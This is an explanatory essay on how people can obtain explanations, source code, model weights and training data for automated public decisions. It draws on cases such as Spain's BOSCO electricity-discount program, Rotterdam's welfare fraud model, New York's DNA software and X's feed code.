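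A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she understandably wanted an explanation.

The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its credit-scoring judgment. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is not an explanation in "a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", the standard quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The organisation might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed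 the result.

This ruling concerns what one person needs to know, and it gives an authority no reason to keep its model secret. Reporters needed Rotterdam's model file to measure bias, even though a welfare recipient would have learned nothing from it.

The court also ruled that an organisation that wants to withhold part of the answer as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

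The harder problem for benefit claimants is that Article 15(1)(h) concerns automated decisions, which the GDPR defines as those based solely on automated processing. The benefits office could reply that its investigators make the decisions. The Court of Justice narrowed this defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A claimant could argue that the office's investigators do so, since they closed only 140 of 2,000 flagged cases without contacting the claimant. She would still have to show that an investigation affects her about as seriously as a legal decision would.

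Article 86 of the AI Act fits her situation better. It gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right applies even when a human took part in the decision, and that the deployer must provide the explanation. The claimant therefore needs to write only to the city, which deployed the system, and not to the software company.

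It is less clear whether she can use this right today. According to the legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless lawmakers had postponed them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it should already apply. But the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in Section 1, and it does not apply to benefit scores until 2 December 2027. Until then, a city could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. She loses nothing by asking for an explanation now and citing the GDPR in the same letter.

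### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses a credit application must send the applicant an adverse-action notice without being asked. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires the lender to do this within 30 days. The notice must either give the lender's specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under the Act's regulation, saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

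A typical reason is "too many recent credit inquiries". The applicant learns where to look, but not how many inquiries the lender counted or how many it would have accepted. The European ruling requires a better explanation, but the Austrian customer had to go to the data protection authority and then through the courts to get that ruling. A good notice would combine the two approaches by arriving without a request and explaining the particular case. Neither American law would help our claimant, because neither covers a fraud score that a city calculates from its own records.

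### Two letters to the same claimant

Here is a letter that only names the system:

> We have selected your claim for review. The office uses an automated risk assessment system to support its staff. The system complies with data protection law, and you can find more information in the municipal algorithm register. An investigator may contact you.

And here is one that she can use:

> On 2 March 2026 a computer score selected your claim for investigation. This does not mean that you did anything wrong. Last year, 80 of every 100 people it selected had correct claims. The score (version 3.1) uses two facts from our records: you have moved house three times in the past two years (14 May 2024, 1 September 2025 and 8 September 2025), and you have missed no appointments. If you had moved only twice, the score would not have selected you. We count house moves because people who move often may have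 outdated details on file. We have not checked whether this is true of people in temporary housing. If a date is wrong, you can contact the investigator named below by 30 March. A tenancy agreement is enough proof. We will correct the record, recalculate the score and close the investigation if the score no longer selects you. Your payments continue in the meantime. The investigator decides whether your claim is correct. If you disagree with the result, you have six weeks to object, and someone who has not worked on your case will decide on your objection. The advice centre can help you free of charge.

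| What the second letter adds | What the claimant can do with it |
|---|---|
| The facts on record, with dates | Notice that the office counted her September move twice |
| The change that would have altered the result | See that this mistake caused the investigation |
| The reason for counting moves | Object to the rule itself, for example if the city rehoused her |
| How often the score selects correct claims | Treat the letter as a check and not an accusation |
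| A contact, a deadline and acceptable proof | Get the record corrected without a lawyer |
| What happens to her payments | Plan for the next few weeks |
| A new person to decide on objections | Avoid having to persuade the same investigator twice |
| The version number | Let an adviser request the right documentation |

Unlike the rest of the letter, the sentences on why the office counts moves give a justification. An explanation describes how the system reached a result, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need justifications to judge whether an outcome is acceptable and to choose the right way to contest it. They draw on existing literature, not a new experiment. The letter illustrates their point, since its recipient would take a wrong date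 to the investigator but an unfair rule to the ombudsman or the city council.

The letter leaves out the weights and the cut-off, so even an office that worries about people gaming the score could send it. Without them, the claimant can check the data but not the calculation. She also has to trust the office that the score uses no other data.

Such a letter is much harder to write for a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's. Many different changes could each have taken a person below the cut-off, and an office could pick the one that embarrasses it least, such as a missed appointment instead of poor Dutch. The office should decide in advance how to choose which facts to mention, and attach the full list of input values for an adviser to check.

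### Do explanations help?

Referring people to existing documents helps few of them. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Among users, 29 percent had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73 percent of builders. Similarly, 28 percent of users felt current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders.

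The people surveyed had chosen to use a chatbot or a similar tool, and most of them joined through an online research platform. Benefit claimants probably know even less about system cards. When Smith and colleagues described an everyday task, 12 percent of users put the system's limits among the three things they most wanted to know, compared with 44 percent for a question about health. This is a useful hint for anyone drafting a letter. The line in the second letter about 80 correct claims in every 100 tells the reader about the system's limits.

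An explanation written for the person concerned can change how they feel about a decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that they had lost a court case in which the court used AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 4.22 with an explanation and 2.82 without one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

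The release presents both changes as good news for courts, but the participants judged an imaginary loss, and the published figures don't separate decisions that deserved an appeal from those that didn't. Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops payments to 100 people, and everyone who objects gets their money back. If 60 object after a curt letter and only 45 after a friendly one, the friendly letter leaves 15 more people without their benefits, even though the office's satisfaction survey will look better. If the only people who stop objecting are those whose decisions were correct, the same letter saves everyone some trouble. Averages for trust or willingness to appeal don't show which of these happened.

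In the researchers' analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. This adds to the worry because, although courts should treat people with respect anyway, a court could write a respectful explanation of a wrong decision as easily as of a right one.

A better experiment would plant a wrong date in half of the files and count how many people find it with each version of the letter. A good letter should lead to more objections from people with an error in their file, but no more from everyone else. An office can learn part of this from its own records by comparing how many objections it receives, and how many succeed, before and after it changes the letter. Few institutions seem to look at this. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that a review of AI in the justice system found that institutions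 measure efficiency but not whether the technology helps people with their legal problems.

### Asking for records that may not exist

Advisers and journalists who want to know about more than one case can file a public-records request. The civil society staff in the Avola study thought these requests were too difficult for most citizens but suited people like themselves.

In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, and every state has a similar law. Private suppliers are the main obstacle. The federal law covers only records that an agency "controls", and software licensed from a company often falls outside it, according to the Knight Institute's essay *Transparency's AI Problem*. In one study of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies, nearly half involved commercial suppliers or partnerships with them. Even when the agency controls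 the records, the supplier can argue that they contain trade secrets. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), an analysis of records laws and court cases on technology such as licence plate readers, finds that state and local officials also regularly rely on exemptions. *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes making openness a condition of the contract. For example, a city that buys a fraud score could require the supplier to hand over test reports and let the city publish them.

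Contracts don't help if the information was never recorded. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published the results of 42 records requests in 23 states about six kinds of prediction program. Trade secrecy was one obstacle, but many agencies had no records of how their programs were designed or how well they worked. Records laws generally don't require an agency to create new documents, so someone who requested Avola's error rates, or the results of Rotterdam's unused bias script, would get nothing.

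Asking is still worthwhile because the lack of a record can be evidence. If the benefits office replies that it holds no results from checks on unflagged claims, an adviser can quote that reply the next time the office calls the score accurate. Requests work best when they name documents that a careful office would have, such as the version log, the memo that set the cut-off, error counts by group and the number of successful objections. The requester should also ask the office to confirm in writing which of these it does not hold.

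## Releasing the source code of rule-based systems

An office or its supplier always has the source code, because the system cannot run without it, even if the office has never counted its errors. Reading the code is most useful when people wrote the system's rules. In the benefits office, a reader would learn more from the code that decides eligibility than from the code for the fraud score, because the fraud score's weights are stored outside the code.

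### Reading the code against the law

The programmers who wrote the eligibility program had to translate each sentence of the regulations into code. A reader can check the translation by comparing the code with the regulations, as in this invented example.

| Regulation | Program | What a reader notices |
|---|---|---|
| Savings above €10,000 end the entitlement. | `if savings >= 10000: refuse` | Someone with exactly €10,000 gets a refusal, but should not. |
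| Children in education count as part of the household until they turn 21. | `if age < 18: count as child` | Families with students aged 18 to 20 get too little. |
| The office may ignore the savings limit in cases of hardship. | No matching line | The program cannot make this exception, so a member of staff has to. |
| No matching rule | `if address is missing: refuse` | Homeless people get a refusal that the law does not allow. |

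The last row is the most serious, because a programmer has in effect made a law that nobody could discover by reading the regulations. A Spanish law article, *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), argues that programs like this should be as public as regulations because they do the same job of settling decisions in advance.

A small coding error can deny a benefit to the people it was meant for. *The Paradox of Efficiency* (Valdivia, 2022), an essay written with a lawyer from the BOSCO case, gives the example of a benefit for households of more than four people who earn less than €15,000. If a programmer reverses the two signs, the program pays households of three or fewer who earn more than €15,000 and refuses large, poor families. A family that applied would see only the refusal, but anyone who compared the code with the rule would notice the error at once.

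A welfare lawyer and a programmer can together read the code of a modest-sized program and check whether it matches the law. Reading becomes unreliable for long programs with many interacting rules, but an expert may be able to prove the match mathematically.

### What a usable release contains

The form of a release matters as much as the decision to release. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that an official body in Germany agreed to show a requester the code of an auditing tool, but he had to read it on a screen at the ministry. He could look for a wrong sign in the code, but he could not run the program on a single case.

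| Part | In the benefits office | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The program as it ran on the day of the decision | The reader studies rules that did not apply to the case |
| Configuration and cut-off values | The file that sets the savings limit at €10,000 | The reader sees the words `savings_limit` but not the amount |
| Dependencies (outside components the program needs) | The component that works out ages from dates of birth, with its version number | The program does not start, or gives different answers |
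| Test cases | 300 invented claims, each with the result that officials expect | Nobody can check that their copy works, or see what officials thought was correct |
| Change history | Who changed each line, when and why | Nobody can tell when an error began and who is owed money |
| Licence | Permission to copy and run the code and to publish findings | A charity's lawyers may advise against using it |
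| Instructions | How to install the program and enter a claim | Only the people who built it can use it |

Configuration is easy to forget because programmers often keep it in a separate file. For example, Spain's electricity discount uses income limits that are multiples of an official index called IPREM. One of the limits for a person living alone is 2.5 times the index, or €21,000 a year, according to *Preguntas frecuentes*, a list of common questions from the ministry, MITECO. A program might contain only the 2.5 and read the index from a file. If nobody updated the file when the index rose, the program would refuse people just under the current limit even though its code was correct.

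Official checklists cover only some of what a person needs to check a decision. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency wants public bodies to publish a licence, documentation, a list of components and a way to report vulnerabilities. This is sensible advice for keeping software secure and letting others reuse it. Someone checking a decision would first want the configuration and test cases, along with separate evidence that the office runs the published version.

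### BOSCO, Spain's electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. In 2018 it was worth 25 or 40 percent, according to CNMC (2018), the country's competition regulator. The government had tightened the rules in 2017, and existing recipients had to reapply. People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO checks whether they meet the conditions and returns a yes or no. No official reviews the result, and the company cannot explain a refusal because it has no access to the data behind it.

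By the deadline at the end of 2018, close to 1.5 million beneficiaries had approval, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who were eligible. AlgorithmWatch adds that BOSCO had turned down more than half a million applications. Many of those refusals may have been correct, but nobody outside the ministry could tell how many were mistakes. Many eligible people also never applied because the process was so complicated.

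Civio, a Madrid foundation that investigates public authorities, found the first errors without seeing any code. It had built an online calculator with the regulator to tell people whether they qualified for the discount. The decree was so complicated that Civio's staff took more than a month to understand it, Eva Belmonte of Civio recalls in Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap*. People then began to call because BOSCO had refused them even though the calculator had told them they qualified. Civio asked the ministry for the program's documentation and code and eventually received the documentation, which showed that BOSCO automatically refused every widow who ticked the box for pensioners, even if her income was low enough to qualify.

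The ministry's list of common questions suggests how this could have happened. A household can qualify because its income is low, or because everyone with an income receives a minimum pension for retirement or permanent disability. A widow's pension is neither of these. The refusals would make sense if the program worked like this:

```
if the applicant ticked "pensioner":
    approve only if the pension conditions are met
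otherwise:
    approve only if income is below the limit
```

In one account, BOSCO failed to check a widow's income after she did not meet the pension conditions. AlgorithmWatch describes the reverse error, in which a retired widow applied on grounds of income and earned too much, and BOSCO never checked whether her status qualified her anyway. The ministry would have to correct a different line of code in each case, and someone with the code could determine in minutes which account is right.

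Civio could find the widows' problem without the code because the problem was in the documentation, which describes what the designers meant the program to do. But a reversed sign like the one in Valdivia's example would be only in the code. Belmonte says that Civio went on with the case to find out whether there were more errors.

### Seven years of refusals

The Civio foundation requested the code in 2018, and the ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical documentation and test results, but not the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property. Civio objected in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) that Spanish law gives no copyright protection to work that public administrations produce, and announced that it was going to court.

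Civio lost its case in December 2021, when a judge accepted the copyright argument and added that releasing the code would endanger public security and national defence, as *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (Civio, 2022) reports. The National Court upheld the ruling in April 2024. It reasoned that hiding the code protects a program because attackers cannot study it for weaknesses, according to the Tribunal Supremo's (2024) summary in its decision on Civio's appeal.

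The Supreme Court overturned these decisions on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, which requires the government to give Civio the source code. Civio has published a detailed account of the court's reasoning.

On intellectual property, the court found that the government had cited only a "mere risk of potential harm" and had never explained what the harm would be. Intellectual property protection is also weaker when a public authority owns the program, particularly if the program is not for sale and exists to serve the public.

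The government had based its security argument on two expert assessments. A ministry official warned that intruders might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or reach applicants' personal data. An expert from the national cryptology centre said that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. The Supreme Court replied that if these assessments were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program. It said the lower courts should have weighed the risk in this case. The court accepted that publication can carry risks but thought that designers can generally foresee them and strengthen a system accordingly. It also noted that the code contains no applicants' data. The court added that outside reviewers might make the program safer, though it admitted that this benefit was as hypothetical as the harm.

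Several facts about BOSCO weighed in favour of release. The program makes the decision itself and gives no reasons. An error in its code has a "multiplier effect" and can deny thousands of people their discount, whereas an official who misreads a form harms one applicant. The court also observed that no independent authority supervised such programs.

Civio takes the ruling to cover any program used by public authorities that affects citizens. The principle is broad, since the court rejected blanket exemptions and described access to public information as a constitutional right. But the court weighed the interests in one case, and an authority could argue that another case differs because a fraud score only sends people to an investigator, or because a private company owns the code. The ruling is also binding only in Spain. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026),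 a legal commentary by free software campaigners, notes that courts elsewhere in the EU have not adopted a common position.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a new project in which Civio plans to request other algorithms, starting with social security and employment services, and to record which authorities defy the ruling and what arguments they use. The article does not mention any delivery of BOSCO's code. Civio's public file on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes the program's functional analysis and use cases but not its code, and no report of a delivery seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

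### Parcoursup and the French law

France's freedom of information authority decided in 2015 that source code is an administrative document like any other, and the Digital Republic Law of 2016 codified this. The law also requires authorities to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and, on request, to explain its main rules.

Parcoursup, France's national platform for university admissions, showed the limits of releasing source code. Universities rank their applicants, and the platform uses the rankings to make offers. In 2018 the government published the code that turns rankings into offers. But most applicants wanted to know how a university had ranked them, and many universities did so partly with local formulas that weighted school grades and other information. A students' union asked for these formulas, and an administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the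 local university to release them. France's highest administrative court overturned the order in June 2019 because a special law on admissions protected the secrecy of the selection committees' deliberations and gave a right to information only to applicants, each about their own case.

In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy on the condition that, after each admissions round, universities publish the criteria they used and how far they relied on algorithms. Next year's applicants can learn roughly what counts from this information, but nobody, including a rejected applicant, can use it to recalculate a ranking.

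The government could therefore cite its open code while the part that decided most applications stayed closed. Anyone who receives a code release should check which steps of the decision it covers. France still offers a better starting point than most countries. In *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes*, Gutiérrez David (2023) finds a growing consensus that source code is a public record unless a specific exemption applies.

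### What a defence expert found in DNA software

Criminal courts provide some of the best evidence of what reading code can achieve, because the defence has a strong reason to read it closely. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, such as traces several people have left on a gun. It calculates how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if a stranger did. Prosecutors used its results in more than 1,300 cases. For over five years the medical examiner's laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code.

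In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence experts for Kevin Johnson, who faced a gun charge, on condition that they kept it confidential. One of the experts, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that, under certain conditions, removed the data from one location in the DNA and calculated the result from the rest.

Dropping a location matters because the program multiplies the results from different locations. Suppose one location points away from the suspect and has a value of 0.1, while the others together have a value of 100. The correct result is 10. If the program drops the first location, a jury would see only a result of 100, which makes the evidence look ten times stronger than it is.

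The judge lifted the confidentiality order in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, and the code became public. Jeanna Matthews, Adams and colleagues then measured the function's effect on 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. It dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7 percent, and shifted the results towards implicating people whose DNA was not in the mixture. These were test samples, not trial evidence, so the study does not show how many defendants the function harmed. But an outsider with the code found the problem within months, after the laboratory had run its validation tests and still presented the program in court as sound.

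### Which rules people can game

The law already makes eligibility rules public, so authorities have a weak argument when they say, as they often do, that people will exploit a rule once they know it. Anyone who wants to lie about their income to get the Spanish discount can read the conditions in BOE's *Real Decreto 897/2017, de 6 de octubre* (2017), the decree that BOSCO applies. Beyond those conditions, the code would reveal only the program's mistakes, which an authority has no good reason to keep secret.

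The argument is stronger for rules that select people for checks. Suppose the benefits office investigated every claimant who declared a monthly rent above €900 and accepted lower figures without proof. If it published this rule, many claimants would soon declare €890. A rule is easy to game when people supply the information themselves, nobody verifies it, and they know the cut-off that triggers a check.

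Other rules are much harder to exploit. People cannot change their age or past employment, and lying about their pension has no effect if the office gets the figure from the pension authority. Sometimes people "game" a rule by doing what the office wants. For example, claimants who learn that missed appointments raise their score may start keeping them, although the office may then lose a useful signal.

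House moves fall in between. A claimant cannot undo a move, but might avoid registering the next one, which would make the office's records worse.

If people could game a rule, an office can withhold that rule and publish the others. It can also select some claims for a visit at random, so that someone who declares a rent of €890 still risks a visit and cannot use the code to predict it. An office should not withhold a whole program because of one line. If it refuses to publish, a requester can ask which input people would falsify and why the office does not verify that input.

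### Trade secrets and security

The Supreme Court's answer on intellectual property depended partly on the state's ownership of BOSCO. A private supplier has a stronger argument that competitors would copy its work. Even then, a supplier that turns a public regulation into code cannot claim the regulation as its secret. It can protect clever engineering, but a claimant's adviser has little interest in that. The order in the Johnson case offers a compromise by letting experts read the code but not pass it on. This works for a court but does less for the public, since defendants in other cases could not use what Adams had found until the experts were free to discuss it. As with test reports, a public body can settle the matter in the contract. The American cybersecurity agency recommends keeping the right to release custom code that contractors write.

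The security objection has become more pressing because AI models are now good at finding flaws in code. In early May 2026 NHS England, which runs England's health service, ordered staff to close several hundred public code repositories. According to *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), the order came after Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported vulnerabilities to NHS England. The project gives selected organisations an advanced model to find weaknesses in their own software. The closures kept little of the code secret, because independent researchers had already copied it.

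Within two weeks, the British government published contrary advice in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that open code can help attackers work faster, especially with AI. But it considers this a modest risk compared with having a flaw and being slow to fix it, since attackers can also probe a running service. It therefore tells departments to keep code open by default. A department that wants an exception must write down who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication and how that could realistically lead to harm.

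The evidence is too thin for this to be the complete rebuttal that Kimmich and John, who campaign for open code, consider it. The government bases its view of the risk on user research, not on a comparison of attacks on open and closed systems, and a poorly maintained program may well be safer closed until someone repairs it. Even the advice says that a program nobody can maintain safely should not stay in service, open or closed. But its three questions about attackers are useful for challenging a refusal to release code, and would have been enough to refute the Spanish government's warning about cryptocurrency.

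Before publishing its code, an office should remove passwords, access keys and the internal addresses of its computers. The British advice also mentions "security thresholds", a term an office might stretch to cover a savings limit or a score cut-off. Security is no reason to leave those numbers out, because they determine what happens to claimants rather than who can get into the computer.

### Does anybody read released code?

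Heartbleed, danah boyd's example of a flaw that nobody noticed in public code, was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message and ask it to send the message back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL failed to check. An attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the other computer's memory, sometimes including passwords.

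The mistake stayed in the public code for over two years. Many people could have read the code, but hardly anyone had the job of reading it. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although large companies depended on it.

Heartbleed is a good argument for paying people to read code. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, eventually found the flaw by reading the code, and a Finnish company found it independently with a testing tool.

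Decision systems are more likely than encryption software to have motivated readers, because people who are refused something have a reason to check the code. Civio spent seven years trying to obtain BOSCO's code, and defence lawyers fought for years to see the DNA software. A small town's program for parking permits will probably attract nobody. For such programs, the authority could pay an outside reviewer, or ask its ombudsman to read the code whenever the rules change. AI may also reduce the work of reading code. A model that can search a hospital's software for security flaws could probably compare an eligibility program with the regulations and list the differences, but a lawyer would still have to decide what the regulations mean.

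### What the code leaves out

Like the technical documentation, the code contains no information about individual claimants, so it cannot reveal a mistake in their records. BOSCO depended on details that applicants gave and electricity companies entered. A clerk who typed the wrong household size could cause a wrong refusal, and the mistake would be visible only in the applicant's own record.

Source code also omits the decisions that staff make themselves. BOSCO suits this kind of disclosure unusually well because it left officials nothing to decide. In the benefits office, however, an investigator can close a case without contacting the claimant, and the program does not determine when. Readers of the code can see that it does not apply the hardship exception in the regulations, but not how often staff grant the exception, if at all.

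Finally, a reader can see from the code what a rule does to one person, but not how many people it affects or who they are. Most people who receive a widow's pension are women, so BOSCO's error must have fallen mainly on women, even if the faulty lines never mentioned sex. A reader who knew about Spanish pensions might have guessed this, but measuring the size of the effect would require running many realistic applications through the program and counting the refusals.

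## Releasing learned models and their training data

Testing on many realistic cases matters even more for a learned model than for written rules, because few people can predict what a model will do from its weights. A provider that calls such a model "open" may have released some or all of the weights, the program that uses them and the training data, and each lets outsiders learn different things.

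### The parts of a release

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and calculates an output | See how the model prepares its inputs, but not obtain a score without the weights |
| Weights | The fitted numbers | Run the model on any case, change one fact at a time and watch the output (with the inference code) |
| Training code | The program that fitted the weights | See what the model learned to predict, and fit a new model to other data |
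| Training data | The past cases | Look for errors and missing groups, trace an output to similar cases, and retrain the model (with the training code) |
| Intermediate versions | Copies of the weights saved during training | Find out when a behaviour first appeared |

If the benefits office publishes its inference code and weights, a claimant's adviser can enter three house moves and get a score of 0.60, but she cannot find out why one move counts as much as four missed appointments. The training data might show her that most of the 9,000 past investigations began with tips about addresses. If she also has the training code, she can retrain the model without those cases and see whether house moves still count as much.

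Retraining a large language model can cost millions. Versions saved during training let researchers start from a late stage and study the effect of the last batch of data at a fraction of the cost.

### Two standards for openness

The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, publishes an Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, all the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". If the developer cannot share some of the data, it must describe where those data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. A summary in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists "all legally shareable data" among the requirements, which goes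 further than the definition's wording.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model release and sorts releases into three classes, of which Class I is the most complete.

| | Open Source AI Definition | Class III | Class II | Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference and training code | Yes | No, only the model's architecture | Yes | Yes |
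| Code for cleaning the data | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | Detailed description | Summary | Summary | The data themselves |
| Intermediate versions | Optional | No | No | Yes |
| Test results | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition requires more information about the data than Class II does, but less than Class I. It doesn't require test results, though even Class III does, so a model can qualify as open source even if its developer has never published how often it is wrong. Neither standard expressly requires disclosure of the cut-off that a deployer chooses, so the benefits office could meet both without revealing who gets investigated.

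Both standards also reject licences that restrict what people may do with a model. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65 percent of models and 72 percent of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence at all. A charity that downloads an unlicensed model may not know whether it can legally publish its findings.

Llama, Meta's family of language models, is probably the best-known example of an "open-weight" release. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download and run the weights, but Meta has not released the training data. The OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the commercial systems that do not meet the Open Source AI Definition. Llama 4 also does not qualify for Class III, because its licence restricts use and Meta published no technical report.

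OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is at the other end of the scale. The OSPO Alliance cites it as an example of open-source AI. The institute released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate versions, which fits the description of Class I.

The institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. If a chatbot built on OLMo told a claimant that the savings limit is €8,000, the tool might find an old council web page with that figure. This would be a useful lead, but it would not prove that the page caused the answer. The tool also finds nothing when a model repeats a false claim in new words. Still, with an open-weight model, nobody outside the company could search the training data at all. The data summaries that California and the EU require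 are no substitute, because they describe the training data only in outline.

### What the Rotterdam reporters did with the model

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows what each part of a release contributes, because reporters obtained the parts one at a time. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe nearly two years of requests to authorities across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access.

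The city refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns. Instead it sent a web page with a chart for each input, such as how long people had lived at their address. The reporters found in the page's code that the city had accidentally included the records of individual people. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes.

Without this accident, the model file would have been much less useful. A reporter could have scored an invented welfare recipient, but Rotterdam investigated the highest-scoring 10 percent, so the reporter couldn't have told whether a score of 0.55 was high without knowing everyone else's scores. The effect of changing one input also depended on the other 314, and made-up values for those might describe a person who could not exist.

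With the records, the reporters could set a cut-off at the top 10 percent of scores. About 9.0 percent of people scored above it when the reporters set everyone's gender to male, compared with 11.3 percent when they set it to female. The ratio of these two figures is the 1.25-fold gap between women and men.

The reporters also compared people as they really appeared in the data, which answers a different question.

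| Attribute | Comparing people as they are | Changing only this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Flagged almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest | 1.09 times, for one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |

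Most of the gap for parents came from other traits they share, such as having been in a relationship. For women, something else about them, perhaps better Dutch, offset part of the penalty for being female. An office that published only the first column could truthfully report a tiny difference between men and women even though its model penalized every woman for her gender.

Age was the most influential input. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. People with money problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without them, although this comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

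The reporters then tested their typical profiles, which combined several attributes. When they changed everyone in the data to match the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when they changed everyone to match the profile of a single Dutch man. More than 26 percent of the migrant mothers scored above the cut-off. But the real cut-off was probably lower, because people in the training data tended to score higher than the city's welfare recipients in general. At the reporters' estimate of the real cut-off, the share rose to nearly 50 percent.

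The training data also revealed a problem that could not be seen in the code or the weights. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The model gave its highest scores to young people, even though it had hardly any examples of them to learn from.

Because the reporters did not have the results of the past investigations, they could show that the model scored women higher, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. Some of their altered records may have described unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, so they repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real records and got mostly similar results. Rotterdam accepted the findings and said it had changed its selection of variables four times before it gave up the model.

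Individual recipients could not tell from any of this whether they had been flagged. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had found that people had no way to know, and this was one reason the city stopped using the model in 2021.

### What X published, and what it kept

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has released much more code than any city, but it is harder to tell what the release reveals. Its "For You" feed determines which posts each user sees, and so how many people an author reaches. In March 2023 the company published much of the code behind the feed. It withheld the weights, the training data, and the code for advertising and detecting harmful content.

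The most informative part was a short list of coefficients that the company's staff had chosen. The system predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it or report it, multiplied each probability by its coefficient, and added up the results. The coefficient for a reply that the post's author then responded to was 150 times the coefficient for a like. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the coefficients revealed a good deal about what the company wanted from the feed, but that without the models and the data nobody could work out why a particular post did well.

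Readers also found labels in the code for whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics and removed them. Readers could not tell from the code alone whether the feed favoured any of these authors.

In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matched the running system, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports. Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that similar earlier offers had fallen short.

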